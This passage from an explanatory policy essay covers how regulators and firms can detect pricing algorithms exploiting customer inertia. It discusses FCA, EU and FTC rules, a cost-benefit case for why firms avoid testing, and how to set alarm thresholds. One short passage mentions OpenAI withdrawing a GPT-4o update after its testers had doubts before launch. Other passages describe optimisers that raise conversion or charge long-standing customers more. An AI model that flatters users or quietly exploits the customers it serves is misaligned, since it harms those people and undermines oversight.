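Insurers must also follow the Consumer Duty, a broader set of FCA rules in force since July 2023. It requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to deal with possible harm proactively. In its 2026 priorities, the FCA tells insurers to test whether their products and services achieve this, and to monitor consumer outcomes closely when they use AI. The priorities don't prescribe a particular test, so a firm can formally comply with measures that would never reveal exploitation.

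According to the accounting firm Grant Thornton's *Consumer Duty*, the FCA found that many firms listed indicators without explaining how these showed a good outcome. Some used operational measures such as conversion, the share of people who go on to buy. The optimiser may itself be raising conversion, in which case conversion can't serve as an independent check. The FCA's *Roadmap for retail insurance* (2025) reports that, in home and travel claims, some firms had too little information to assess outcomes for vulnerable customers.

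Outsiders can use the FCA's published "value measures", which include complaint rates and the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. A low payout share may point to high margins, but these measures don't compare new customers with long-standing ones, so they can't reveal price-walking.

### Duties in the European Union and the United States

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create. They must do this at least once a year, and before they launch features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also pay for an independent audit every year. Approved researchers can apply for internal data to study the same risks, under detailed rules that took effect on 29 October 2025. In principle, they could ask for the results of A/B tests and check whether a feed kept people watching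 longer than they wanted.

Researchers still depend on the platform's cooperation. The platform can ask for changes to a request if the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to data that was already public. These duties to provide access don't apply to insurers, or to a companion app with a few million users.

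A New York law enacted in 2025 requires many sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Insurers are exempt. The notice would help a tester find prices worth comparing, but it doesn't reveal which data the algorithm used or whether the price went up.

The FTC can demand more detail because it can order companies to supply information for a study without accusing them of breaking the law. In July 2024 it sent such orders to eight companies that offer pricing tools based on personal data. Its initial findings, published in January 2025, described tools that could use a person's location, browsing history and mouse movements, but included no measurement of whether passive customers paid more.

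### Why a company may not look

A company that finds exploitation must either give up the revenue or keep going with a document that proves it knew. Suppose a practice earns £10 million a year, and a regulator has a 20% chance of catching it. The fine is £20 million if the company didn't know about the exploitation and £60 million if it did.

| What the company does | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Never tests | £10m − 20% × £20m = £6m |
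| Tests and carries on | £10m − 20% × £60m = −£2m |
| Tests and stops | £0 |

If the company tests, carrying on becomes unprofitable, so it does best by not testing. A duty to test can change this if breaking it is expensive. With an additional £30 million fine for having no test results, the expected gain from never testing also falls to zero.

Internal records can create legal risk. In the Prime case, the FTC publicised comments by Amazon staff that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world" and that leading people into unwanted subscriptions was "an unspoken cancer". US law lets the FTC seek civil penalties in such cases from companies that knew they were breaking a rule. But a company can't rely on ignorance, since the law also covers knowledge that a court can fairly infer from the circumstances.

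Neglect, rather than calculation, may also keep companies from checking. The FCA's 2018 review concluded that home insurers' oversight was too weak for them to assess reliably whether they treated customers fairly. The FCA wrote to insurers' chief executives about this, and a year later it still found wide variation in how well firms supervised their pricing.

### Companies that found and fixed a problem

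The few insurers that dropped pricing variables correlated with vulnerability show that a firm can run this kind of check and act on it. The FCA was already investigating the market when it reported this, so the insurers may have been responding to pressure.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is a clearer case of a company correcting itself, since no regulator had ordered it. But OpenAI acted only after the problem had become obvious to the public, even though its own testers had doubts before launch.

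A regulator's scrutiny can prompt companies to act before there is a new rule. During a study of premium finance, the loans that let customers pay for insurance monthly, the FCA challenged firms to show that they offered fair value. More than half of those firms have since cut their prices or changed how they review prices, according to the FCA's 2026 priorities. After the study began, the cost of paying monthly fell by an estimated £157 million a year, although other factors may have contributed.

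### Setting the threshold for an alarm

An insurer that sets prices by what customers cost to serve can look as if it is price-walking. Chan and colleagues give the example of customers who phone instead of using a website. These customers cost more to serve and are more likely to be elderly, a group that price-walking may have hit especially hard.

Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 groups of policies. In 50 of them, the insurer exploits inertia, and margins rise by an average of 2 percentage points with each year of tenure. In the other 950, margins rise by an average of 0.5 points for innocent reasons. Within each set, the annual rise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

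| Alarm if margins rise each year by more than | Exploitative groups caught | Exploitative groups missed | Innocent groups flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 49 | 1 | 151 |
| 1.5 points | 42 | 8 | 22 |
| 2 points | 25 | 25 | 1 |

Lowering the threshold from 2 points to 1.5 catches 17 more exploitative groups and adds 21 false alarms, which seems worthwhile. Lowering it to 1 point catches only seven more and adds 129 false alarms. If each investigation costs £20,000, this second change costs about £2.7 million. If exploitation costs the customers in each group £200,000 a year, catching seven more groups saves customers £1.4 million a year. The second change is therefore worthwhile only if the exploitation would otherwise continue for about two years or more, as price-walking did for more than five years after the FCA's first papers on it.

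A low threshold is easier to justify if the first check is cheap. The regulator could have insurers price a sample of renewing customers as new ones. If this cleared most innocent groups for £1,000 each, the extra false alarms would cost far less.

### What should follow an alarm

If the first check shows the same price for new and renewing customers, the rising margin probably comes from differences between the people who stay and those who leave. The investigator should still check whether new customers are joining at that price, because brand cycling would also pass the first check.

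If the prices differ, the insurer should have to show that costs explain the gap. Suppose renewing customers pay £30 more, and the insurer says this is because they phone more often. Each customer who phones costs an extra £15 a year, and 60% of renewing customers phone, compared with 20% of new ones. The difference of 40 percentage points explains £6 of the gap (40% of £15) and leaves £24 unexplained. The investigator can also check whether new customers who phone pay the extra £15. If only renewing customers pay it, the insurer is charging them for how long they have been customers.

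It only makes sense after that to pay for slower work, such as reading the experiment logs, retraining the model without suspected proxies or asking a random group of customers to make an active choice. With a chatbot, the equivalent first step is to reword the suspicious pair of conversations, run them again and have people read the answers before examining the model's activations.

A test can detect real harm even when the cause is innocent. After the ban, FCA supervisors found technical errors that had led firms to overcharge customers unintentionally, and the firms had to compensate them. The company should also rerun the original test after the repair, since a retrained pricing model may charge the same people more in another way.
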